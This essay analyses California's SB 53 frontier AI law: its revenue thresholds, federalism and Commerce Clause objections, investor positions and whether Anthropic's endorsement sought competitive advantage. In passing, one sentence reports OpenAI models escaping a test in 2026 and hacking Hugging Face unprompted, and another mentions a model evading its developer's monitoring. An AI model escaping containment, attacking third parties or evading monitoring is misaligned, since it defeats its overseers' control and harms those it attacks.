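This objection is stronger than the one about layoffs, but exposure to lawsuits also has benefits. If directors learned of a serious danger and ignored it, a plaintiff ought to be able to prove it. SB 53's own penalty stops at $1 million per violation, so fear of a much larger private lawsuit may do more to make directors pay attention. However, a manager who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the company's response will probably ask the company's lawyer to write it, which would make it less candid.

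### The economics of the $500 million threshold

Chilson noted that economists generally dislike rules that apply only to firms above a certain size. Such rules impose different costs on companies that do the same thing, and they can discourage companies from growing. He cited France, where a firm takes on extra legal obligations when it reaches fifty employees.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the duties SB 53 imposes only on large developers cost $5 million a year, whatever the company's size, and a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue.

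| Annual revenue | Profit before these costs | Cost of the extra duties | Profit after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 million | $99.8 million | $0 | $99.8 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| $501 million | $100.2 million | $5 million | $95.2 million |
| $525 million | $105 million | $5 million | $100 million |
| $900 million | $180 million | $5 million | $175 million |

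The company with $501 million in revenue sells $2 million more than the one with $499 million but earns $4.6 million less profit. A company that stops at exactly $500 million earns more than one that grows past that point but stays below $525 million. This is the "cliff" Chilson had in mind, and it might discourage a challenger from growing large enough to compete with the leaders.

How much the $500 million threshold matters depends on what the extra duties cost and how fast the company is growing. If they cost $500,000, the company recovers the lost profit once its revenue reaches $502.5 million, so it would hardly notice the threshold. A company on its way to $900 million has no reason to stop growing at $500 million, even if the duties cost $5 million. The law uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that crosses the threshold in 2026 has until 2027 to prepare. The threshold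 should matter most to a slow-growing company with revenue near $500 million, but such a company is unlikely to be training a frontier model.

Chilson also objected that the threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. He cited an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, retailers and hospital systems. Any of them that trained its own frontier model would immediately take on the heavier duties, which slightly discourages them from trying. But he admitted that nearly all of them would license a model from someone else anyway, because training one is expensive and difficult. He predicted that California would eventually regulate those licensees too.

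He also raised the general problem that size thresholds can reward large buyers for outsourcing regulated work to small, exempt firms. SB 53 makes this difficult. Its affiliate rule stops a bank from avoiding the threshold by setting up a small subsidiary. If the bank hired an independent startup instead, the bank's payment for the training would count as the startup's revenue.

Chilson's simplest objection was that the exemption contradicts the law's purpose. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant. He attributed the exemption to Senator Wiener's coalition-building and advised small developers to assume that legislators would narrow or remove it as soon as they had the votes.

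### Why exempt smaller developers at all?

Chilson granted that the exemption had a practical case. Compliance on this scale is expensive, and sparing smaller firms arguably keeps the law from becoming a "moat" that protects established companies, which can best afford to comply, from new rivals. If the extra duties cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, they would take 25 percent of the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales, but 1 percent at $500 million and 0.01 percent at $50 billion.

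This reply and Chilson's objection both assume that compliance is expensive. Ball expected the burden to be small. If he was right, the cliff at $500 million distorts little, but startups also need an exemption less. If compliance costs millions, legislators have to choose between the cliff and a heavy burden on the smallest firms. SB 53 partly avoids that choice by giving smaller developers a few basic duties, though phasing in the rest would have made the change more gradual.

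### Should one state set policy for the country?

Thierer's objection would apply even to a well-drafted California law. In late August 2025, he and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, published *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* through the R Street Institute. They warned of the "California effect", in which companies follow California's rules everywhere because the state's market is too large to give up, so people in Ohio live with a policy they had no vote on.

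Thierer developed the point before a House subcommittee on 18 September, after the legislature had passed SB 53 and before Newsom signed it. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he argued that the idea of states as laboratories for policy fails when one or two large states in effect impose their rules on everyone else. He wanted Congress to block state regulation of frontier models and labs because he thought its national costs would outweigh any local benefits. He also argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted to give the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

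Frazier (2025) argued in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* that AI was a harder case for state regulation than other products. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, but AI companies do not train a separate version of their leading model for each state. A state that changes how companies train models therefore changes the product for the whole country, a point on which critics also built a constitutional argument. Frazier thought states should govern how people use AI within their borders, such as in schools or policing, and leave the regulation of model development to the federal government.

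This argument is stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53, which does not tell anyone how to train a model. If California requires a company to publish its framework, people in Ohio can read it too, but the requirement does not change their chatbot. SB 53 does have some effect outside California, because a company must keep its promise of a safeguard and will probably apply it to the one model it sells everywhere, but the company chooses that safeguard. Frazier himself called the bill's regular review of its definitions "a step in the right direction", since most laws stay on the books long after they are out of date.

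### Which of these objections were about SB 53?

Thierer and Frazier's August article was mostly about other bills. They thought AB 1018, which dealt with automated decisions in areas such as hiring, was probably the most disruptive of the nearly 50 AI bills then pending in California. They cited a legislative estimate that the bill could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

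The article gave SB 53 only part of one paragraph. Thierer and Frazier repeated a trade association's warning that the bill would reach beyond frontier models, and complained that nobody could tell who would count as a large developer, because the Attorney General would decide later. That complaint was overstated even in August, because the bill already had a $100 million revenue threshold, though it let the Attorney General adjust the definition. The complaint was the article's most specific objection to SB 53, and it was out of date within about two weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the September amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition and left any change to the legislature.

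Thierer and Frazier's figures on small companies don't apply to SB 53 either. They wrote that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a typical startup has about $55,000 a month to spend. The fees would take 11 percent of a month's budget, and a dozen such rules would hurt the company. But a company with that budget cannot train a model with 10^26 operations, so SB 53 doesn't cover it. Thierer and Frazier also recommended that Congress adjust some requirements to the size of the firm, which is close to the kind of rule Chilson disliked.

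The libertarian magazine Reason published a similar argument after the Senate dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation in the summer of 2025. *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* quoted Chilson and Thierer but did not mention SB 53. Chilson cited the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions as an example of a state experiment whose effects had spread beyond the state.

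Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard. He mainly criticized New York's RAISE Act, objecting to its independent audits, its reasonableness standards and its requirement to keep records for five years. Of these, the enacted SB 53 includes only a narrower record-keeping requirement, which covers the unredacted copies of published documents.

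Not everyone in the article should be counted as an opponent of SB 53. Reason Foundation, which publishes the magazine, accepted the law. A person can distrust California's influence over the rest of the country and still think this law does little damage.

### The reply that Congress had not acted

Supporters of SB 53 answered that Congress was not doing the job California had taken on. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president had helped lead Newsom's working group, wrote that the law "fills a void Congress has left open". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* described Congress as deadlocked over AI legislation when Newsom signed the bill. Wiener told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the conversations behind SB 1047 had included people who worried about relying on companies' non-binding pledges.

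U.S. states can generally protect their residents' safety until Congress overrides them, and SB 53 provides for this. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let companies meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. The law also overrides local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, so that a company does not face different rules in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

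Thierer also answered that states already had general laws, such as those on consumer protection and discrimination, to deal with real harms from AI. But those laws, like the courts Ball relied on, mostly work after someone has been hurt. Thierer's point about expertise is better, since a state emergency office may struggle to assess a report that a model has evaded its developer's monitoring. However, SB 53 lets the state pass such reports to federal officials, who may know more.

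The reply does not prove that a gap in federal law always needs filling. Congress might leave a technology alone on purpose, as Thierer thought it had wisely done with the early internet. In 2025, however, it had neither regulated frontier models nor stopped the states from doing so. Tran (2025) suggested in *Governing Frontier AI* that SB 53 could become the blueprint for a coherent national framework. Thierer did not want California to write that blueprint, but he told the subcommittee that Congress could consider "light-touch" rules of its own, including transparency requirements. A federal law similar to SB 53 might have met his main objection, though not Chilson's.

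## What positions did venture investors take?

Venture investors had no common position on SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, criticised the law, mainly because the firm wanted Congress, not the states, to govern the national AI market. An investment fund and several start-ups supported the bill. Some of the best-known investors in Californian politics can't fairly be put on either side.

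### Andreessen Horowitz's objection

When Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said that it had "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but that it "misses an important mark by regulating how the technology is developed" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He thought this could squeeze out start-ups, slow innovation and entrench the biggest companies. He wanted the federal government to lead, and found recent talks with the House and Senate about a national standard encouraging.

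His comment in *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that states should "target harmful uses through consumer protection laws and similar safeguards" instead of telling technologists how to build. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the state should prosecute the criminal and not regulate how the model is trained.

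Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who had written with Thierer, compared AI to cars in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation with two of the firm's executives. He thought California could set speed limits and decide who gets a driving licence, but should not redesign every car's engine. He listed SB 53 among the laws that change how AI develops, though he added "depending on who you ask".

He was right to hedge. SB 53 is closer to a rule that a carmaker must publish its crash-test procedure and then follow it.

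The firm's rule works well for fraud, which is already illegal and has a culprit to punish, but less well for the disasters SB 53 addresses, because prosecution, like the lawsuits Ball relied on, mostly comes after the harm. Sometimes no user is culpable, as when OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to.

In its own comment, the newsletter raised an objection similar to McCune's, arguing that nobody knows a model's potential applications until someone builds them. That is a good reason not to ban a model in advance, but a weaker one for not asking the developer what it tested for.

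### Why oppose a law that spares most start-ups?

Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the worries about start-ups "overblown". He said the law covers only companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which a tiny start-up cannot afford (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

Woodside was right about the typical start-up. A company that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53. A well-funded start-up that trains its own frontier model before it has much revenue has only the few basic duties that apply to every frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall only on the biggest companies, so it is hard to see how the law would entrench them.

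SB 53 also provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, promoted the cluster as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. But the consortium depends on funding from the legislature, and its job is to write a plan by January 2027, so the benefit to start-ups was distant.

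McCune argued that SB 53 set a bad precedent. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* quoted his comment to Reuters that the law's "biggest danger" was that it encouraged states to take the lead in governing a national market. He said this would create "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups lacked the resources to navigate.

This explains why the exemptions did not persuade the firm, but the danger depends on what other states copy. If all 50 states passed SB 53 word for word, the legal research company would still owe nothing. If ten states passed versions without either threshold, each costing a small company $50,000 a year, the same company would pay $500,000 a year. McCune therefore mostly feared later laws that SB 53 might make easier to pass.

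The firm may have had another reason, which McCune did not give. Venture funds make much of their money from the few companies that become very large, so they hope their best AI start-ups will outgrow the exemption.

### The constitutional argument

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal and policy officer, gave a legal basis for its view that states should leave AI development alone. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued on 2 September that several state AI measures might be unconstitutional. They discussed New York's RAISE Act, California's AB 1018 and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. They did not mention SB 53, though parts of the argument would apply to it.

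The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law on a subject. Lawyers call the inferred limit the dormant Commerce Clause, and it has three parts:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, as New Jersey did when it closed its landfills to their rubbish.
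- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders.
- A state may not burden interstate commerce to a degree that is "clearly excessive" in relation to the law's local benefits.

SB 53 treats Texan and Californian developers alike, so a challenger would have to rely on the second or third part. Courts call the third part Pike balancing, after a 1970 case. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, illustrated it in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained* with an Iowa ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard elsewhere in the Midwest. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads to smaller vehicles. Iowa claimed a safety benefit, but the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones it allowed. The court struck down the ban because it imposed a heavy burden with almost no benefit.

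The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023 with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. Out-of-state producers sued and lost. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the Court stressed that farmers could choose to convert their whole business to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and that they could pass on at least some of the cost to consumers.

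Having such choices is less certain to defeat a challenge than this account suggests. Mezzina said that only four justices thought a business suffers no relevant burden if it can change its methods, and that five disagreed. Lower courts may still have to follow the four under a rule for finding the controlling opinion in a divided decision. Pike balancing survives because six justices wanted to keep it.

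*Ross* also narrowed the ban on states regulating other states. As Mezzina read the decision, a law is not invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere. California had regulated a sale in California, even if Iowa farmers had to rebuild their barns. A law against raising pigs cruelly in Iowa if the pork later reached California would be more doubtful, because it would regulate the farm directly.

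Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI developers have fewer ways to limit the effects of a state law than pork producers do. Anyone can download an open model and use it in any state, whatever the developer wants. A developer cannot comply by publishing a safety document that covers only one state, and it cannot easily pass on the cost of a product it gives away.

They also doubted the benefits, arguing that a malicious developer could complete all the required paperwork and still release something harmful. On costs, they cited a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones. These figures are weak evidence against SB 53 because it exempts small companies from most of its duties.

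### Does SB 53's publication duty pass the test?

Suppose a developer in Austin, Texas, has $2 billion in revenue and trains a frontier model there. It must therefore publish both documents SB 53 requires. The choices that mattered in *Ross* look different for this company.

| Choice | Pork producer | Developer in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Convert every barn | Publish one set of documents |
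| Treat California separately | Keep a separate supply of pork | Of little use, since everyone can read a web page |
| Leave California | Sell the pork elsewhere | Block Californian users, which is feasible for a hosted service but not for an open model |
| Pass on the cost | Charge more for pork | Charge more, unless the product is free |

A developer has fewer choices than a farmer, but it needs them less. It can publish the same documents in all 50 states at no extra cost, whereas complying everywhere is expensive for a farmer. The developer must also follow its framework, which may cost more than writing it, but it chose the commitments itself.

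The next step is to weigh the burden against the benefit. Suppose the duty costs each of ten developers $5 million a year, which is 0.25 percent of the Austin company's revenue. The total would be $50 million a year. If the only benefit were a lower chance of a disaster that did $1 billion of damage in California, the law would have to reduce the yearly chance by five percentage points to break even. If developers already write most of these documents and the extra cost is only $500,000 each, a reduction of half a percentage point would be enough. A judge has no good way of knowing whether the law achieves either reduction.

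Ramaswamy and Perault, executives at the firm, later examined this problem in *The Evidence Gap* (2026). They observed that the 1970 decision gave judges no method for measuring costs and benefits. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, since a law fails only if its burden is clearly excessive, but nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much. They conceded that judges without evidence might strike down good laws as well as uphold bad ones.

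Venture investors wanted legislators to attach estimates of costs and benefits to every AI bill, and a government office to check every six to twelve months whether the estimates were accurate. The annual state reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints under SB 53 may help a court judge the law's benefits, but the law does not require anyone to collect data on compliance costs.

Because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safeguards, its burden is fairly small but its benefit is hard to prove. That probably favours the state under a test that strikes down only clearly excessive burdens. William Jay, another lawyer on the firm's panel, made a similar point about disclosure rules in general. He said the burden might not look very large, and if a court were only balancing costs and benefits, it "might not be a huge obstacle".

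Jay was more concerned about laws that stop a developer from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed its disclosures with one state. SB 53 comes close to this, because it requires the transparency report by the time a model is released and does not say that the release must be in California. Read literally, it would apply to the Austin company even if the company released the model only to Texans. California would then be regulating a transaction between a Texan company and its Texan customers, which makes this a better argument against SB 53 than the one about cost.

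Allon Kedem, the third member of the panel, gave the best reply. Legislators often write laws in general terms, and courts then read them as applying only inside the state to avoid a constitutional problem. If a court read SB 53 this way, the Austin company would have no obligations under it as long as it kept its model out of California. If it sold there, it would be in much the same position as the pork producer. Developers of open models would still be a difficult case, because they cannot control where people use their models.

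Also, 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, according to Nolan. California can regulate these companies within its own borders, so a developer based in another state would make a more convincing challenger.

Frazier also complained that some sponsors of state AI bills openly say they are acting for the whole country because Congress has not. Newsom invited this criticism when he promoted SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. None of the doctrine's three parts forbids a state from hoping that others will copy its laws, but Pike balancing counts only local benefits, so in court California would have to defend SB 53 by what it does for Californians.

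A challenger might do better with a free speech claim. Perault and Ramaswamy pointed out that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had found that comparable disclosure laws for social media companies violated the First Amendment by burdening speech. They mentioned this only as a related burden, but it may be the more direct threat to SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish information.

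No dormant Commerce Clause case against SB 53 was known in April 2026, when Ramaswamy and Perault reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had just sued over Colorado's AI Act, partly on this ground. They mentioned no suit against the Californian law. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) still listed SB 53 among the state's current laws on 17 November. He also wrote that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation was targeting California's laws, so the federal government could still bring a challenge.

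### Investors and start-ups on the official lists

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents on 11 September 2025. One investment fund, Trevi Digital Assets Fund, was among the supporters. The supporters also included several companies much smaller than Anthropic: Elicit, Scorecard, Depict.ai, Eon Systems and Earningsstream LLC.

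Two of their chief executives explained why. Andreas Stuhlmüller heads Elicit, which makes AI tools that help researchers analyse academic papers. In a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, he said clear standards would make future technology more trustworthy and speed up responsible innovation. Darius Emrani heads Scorecard, which runs a platform for people who build AI agents, and had worked as an engineer on self-driving cars. He thought transparency had made that industry safer and could do the same for agents.

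Wiener's press release quoted both Emrani and the chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment organisation, who praised the bill and said that smart guardrails "supercharge" innovation. Steve Newman, who co-founded eight technology start-ups, including the one whose product became Google Docs, called the bill reasonable and well informed.

These endorsements show that people who build companies could welcome the law. But a company that makes research tools or tests agents does not normally train frontier models, so SB 53 would cost it little or nothing. It might even benefit from reading about the risks of the models it builds on. The start-ups McCune was defending mostly had no duties under the law either, so neither side's start-ups offer much evidence about what compliance would cost.

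Andreessen Horowitz is on neither official list, although McCune criticised the law publicly, so an investor's absence from the lists does not mean it was neutral. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups, is also on neither list, and no statement from it on SB 53 itself has surfaced.

### Investors with no clear position

Transformer suggested that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and longtime ally of Newsom, might persuade the governor that SB 53 was too similar to SB 1047. This was speculation, and Conway has made no known public statement on SB 53.

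In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, Joe Lonsdale, an investor and a founder of the data company Palantir, supported a 2025 proposal in Congress to use federal funds to discourage states from regulating AI. He objected to "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI" but wanted states to keep their ordinary civil and criminal laws. His example was a Tennessee law that lets artists sue when someone imitates their voice with AI.

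Lonsdale also claimed that the largest technology companies were thrilled by the prospect of a patchwork of state rules, because only they could afford to navigate it. The response to SB 53 doesn't fit that claim very well. Chris Lehane of OpenAI complained that state-by-state rules cause friction and duplication, and McCune said much the same on behalf of start-ups.

Lonsdale did not mention SB 53 in his article. Someone with his views might have opposed it as one more state law, or tolerated it because it spared small companies.

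The comments that Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, made about SB 1047 do not establish that he opposed SB 53. The two bills differed enough for a person to reject one and accept the other, as Ball did. Two other prominent investors, David Sacks and Reid Hoffman, publicly disagreed about the conduct of Anthropic, the law's main corporate supporter, but their disagreement does not establish what either thought of the law.

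## Why did Anthropic endorse SB 53, and was it seeking an advantage over rivals?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It said the bill would require all large developers to make disclosures that Anthropic already made, so that competition would not push them to stop disclosing. Five weeks later David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to obtain regulation that was hurting start-ups. The law's terms give little support to the claim about start-ups, but it is harder to rule out that Anthropic wanted to bind its larger rivals to rules that suited it.

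### The letter to the legislature

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" rather than by a patchwork of state rules. But it said AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached agreement. Andreessen Horowitz also preferred federal rules but had come to the opposite conclusion about the bill.

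Anthropic also argued that SB 53 mostly wrote existing practice into law. The company already published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it tests its models and limits their risks as they become more capable, and it issued system cards with new models. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED that if his company could do this while growing fast, other large companies could too.

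Amodei thought SB 53 could have gone further. He had found SB 1047 too rigid, and in August 2024 he told Newsom only that the amended version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

### Why a company might want its own promises made compulsory

Anthropic warned the legislature that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models might have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. This argument can hold even if every company would prefer to be careful.

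Suppose companies A and B share a market worth $200 million in profit. Each can spend $10 million testing its next model for dangerous abilities, or skip the tests and release the model sooner. If only one skips, it takes $120 million of the profit by releasing early and leaves $80 million for the other. Skipping also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would damage trust in both companies. Suppose that each time a company skips, this added risk costs each of them $15 million on average.

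| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A earns $90 million, B earns $90 million | A earns $55 million, B earns $105 million |
| A skips | A earns $105 million, B earns $55 million | A earns $70 million, B earns $70 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $15 million more by skipping the tests. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn $70 million each. They would have earned $90 million each if both had tested, but a company that tests alone earns only $55 million. Both would therefore gain from a law that made them test.

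SB 53 differs somewhat from that law because each developer decides what its own framework promises and can revise it. A $1 million fine also wouldn't outweigh a $15 million gain. In this example, SB 53 works only if a company that is seen to skip testing loses more than $15 million as a result, perhaps because business customers leave or injured people sue. If the loss is $20 million, A earns $85 million by skipping when B tests and $50 million by skipping when B also skips, so it does better by testing in both cases.

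Anthropic's argument is stronger for disclosure than for safety. Its July proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), said that a law would stop developers from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures, and SB 53 does roughly that. In December, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) said that the law kept developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", which is accurate because they can still abandon them openly.

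In December, Anthropic published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. SB 53's duties to follow a framework and explain changes to it presumably apply only to the new document. Anthropic cannot legally mislead the public in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk, but it can more easily drop a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

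### A late endorsement of a narrower bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 eight months after Senator Wiener introduced it, three days after its last amendment and four days before the Assembly passed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an earlier staff analysis of the text as amended on 8 July, did not list the company as a supporter.

Anthropic had already influenced the bill by the time it endorsed it. Staff reported that Wiener had agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. The company's July proposal had given about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, as examples of a possible threshold. The amendment used only the revenue test. Ball later proposed a spending test for a federal law.

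Anthropic endorsed the text that became law, not the tougher July version. Its letter described confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, whereas the July version would have made companies publish those assessments. The September amendments had also dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

A company might reasonably wait for the final wording before endorsing a bill, but an endorsement from Anthropic in July would have given Wiener a major developer's support while other companies were pressing him to weaken the bill. The letter, as quoted by the committee, did not mention the loss of the audits. Under Anthropic's own proposal, developers would only have certified their own compliance, so the September text was closer to what the company wanted on that point.

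The endorsement probably mattered more to Newsom than to the legislature. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, and KQED suggested that Anthropic's support might help convince him to sign this one.

### Sacks's accusation

The charge against Anthropic began with "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay that Jack Clark, a co-founder and the company's head of policy, shared on 13 October. He argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025).

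Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company shapes regulation for its own benefit, often to burden rivals. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

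That last remark is at least indirectly about SB 53. Newsom had signed the law two weeks earlier, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Axios also connected the quarrel to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the White House had supported and Anthropic had called "too blunt".

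In a December interview reported in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), Sacks said start-ups would struggle to comply with "50 different states running in 50 different directions". McCune had made the same patchwork argument for Andreessen Horowitz. It concerns the difficulty of complying with many different state laws, not the cost of SB 53 itself.

Much of the rest of the quarrel was about national politics rather than who pays for SB 53. Sacks accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he also said the company had deliberately presented itself as an enemy of the administration. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".

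Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, addressed the law more directly. He accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Thierer had made a similar objection to California's reach, but Krishnan also accused the safety groups of bad faith.

### The replies from Clark, Amodei and Hoffman

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. According to The Decoder, he said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress had made no progress. He compared the law's disclosures to labels on food and medicine, and thought simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone in the industry.

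He also wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that he thought nuclear power had suffered. This motive is commercial as well as public-spirited, since an AI company has a lot to lose if a disaster turns the public against the technology. But every developer shares that interest, so it does not explain why Anthropic would want to harm its competitors.

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had "proposed an early version" of this exemption. The committee's July analysis supports his claim about Anthropic's proposal, but "exempted" is too strong because a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has a few basic duties.

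He added that tens of thousands of start-ups used Anthropic's products, so damaging them would make no sense. That argument applies to start-ups that build on Claude, but not to those that train competing models. A company seeking regulatory capture would protect its customers and burden its competitors. The exemption is better evidence against that motive because it covers both kinds of start-up.

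Most of Amodei's other points answered the political complaints. He mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and studies of political bias in chatbots.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He put Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same group, saying that all were trying to deploy AI safely, according to Nolan. His defence concerned Anthropic's behaviour, not SB 53, and he said that Greylock had invested in Anthropic.

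Sacks had ties to the industry too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that Craft Ventures, the firm he co-founded, had that July funded an AI start-up serving federal contractors. Sacks and the firm said they had sold large parts of their AI holdings. Both men's interests are a reason to check their claims against the law.

### Who bears the law's costs?

If Anthropic had used SB 53 to hold back competitors, the heaviest duties would probably fall on small challengers, and its rivals' costs would rise while Anthropic was exempt or barely affected. The table below compares five kinds of company, assuming that all but the last have trained frontier models. The costs in the last column are judgements based on the duties, not measurements.

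| Company | What SB 53 adds | Likely extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports to the state, possible fines, and legal force for practices it already followed | Small |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Much the same, since they had similar practices | Small |
| A large developer that published little | Nearly all the duties at once | Largest |
| A developer with $50 million in revenue | Basic facts at release, incident reports, honesty and whistleblower rules | Small, with no fines under the act |
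| A start-up that builds on Claude | Nothing | None directly |

The law's heavier duties applied to Anthropic too, from the first day. Amodei wrote that the company's revenue had grown from an annual rate of $1 billion to $7 billion over nine months of 2025, and even at the lower rate, nine months would bring in $750 million. The duties posed little threat to Anthropic, however, because the maximum penalty for a violation was $1 million, which the company earned about every 75 minutes at the higher rate.

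A start-up that builds on Claude could still pay indirectly if Anthropic raised its prices. If the law cost Anthropic $5 million a year and the company had $7 billion in annual revenue, passing on the full cost would add about $71 to the bill of a customer that spends $100,000 a year on Claude.

For a new competitor that has just passed the threshold, the same $5 million would be 14 times as large a share of revenue as it would be for Anthropic.

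### The case for the charge

The charge that Anthropic sought an advantage is more convincing if it means an advantage over larger rivals rather than start-ups. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53 would create "a level playing field". A company that pays for safety work its rivals could skip has good reason to want one.

The two-company example shows how much a careful company might gain from a law. Suppose A's founders insist on testing whether or not B does. Without a law, B skips testing and A earns $55 million. If a law makes B test, A earns $90 million, while B's profit falls from $105 million to $90 million. The law raises A's profit by $35 million, partly at B's expense, which would give A a reason to support it even if its founders cared nothing about safety.

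SB 53 also closely matches Anthropic's existing practices, so rivals with different systems might have to change more. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had warned legislators about "granting competitive advantages" where companies disagreed over the bill's details, though they did not name Anthropic.

Axios suggested that Anthropic's work on regulation might also help it recruit researchers who care about safety. A company that supports a mild law may also gain some influence over later regulation.

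Anthropic's leaders could be sincere about their fears and still have sought an advantage, because people can believe in a rule and also profit from it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried but called the company's mission hypocritical, since it benefits from treating safety as a problem while continuing to build AI.

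### The case against it

The advantage was probably small, because Anthropic's main rivals already did much of what SB 53 requires. If a rival already tests its models, a law requiring those tests changes neither company's profit. The law then helps Anthropic only if the rival would otherwise have stopped testing later. Anthropic said it feared this would happen, but such a distant and uncertain gain is a weak motive for trying to turn regulation against rivals.

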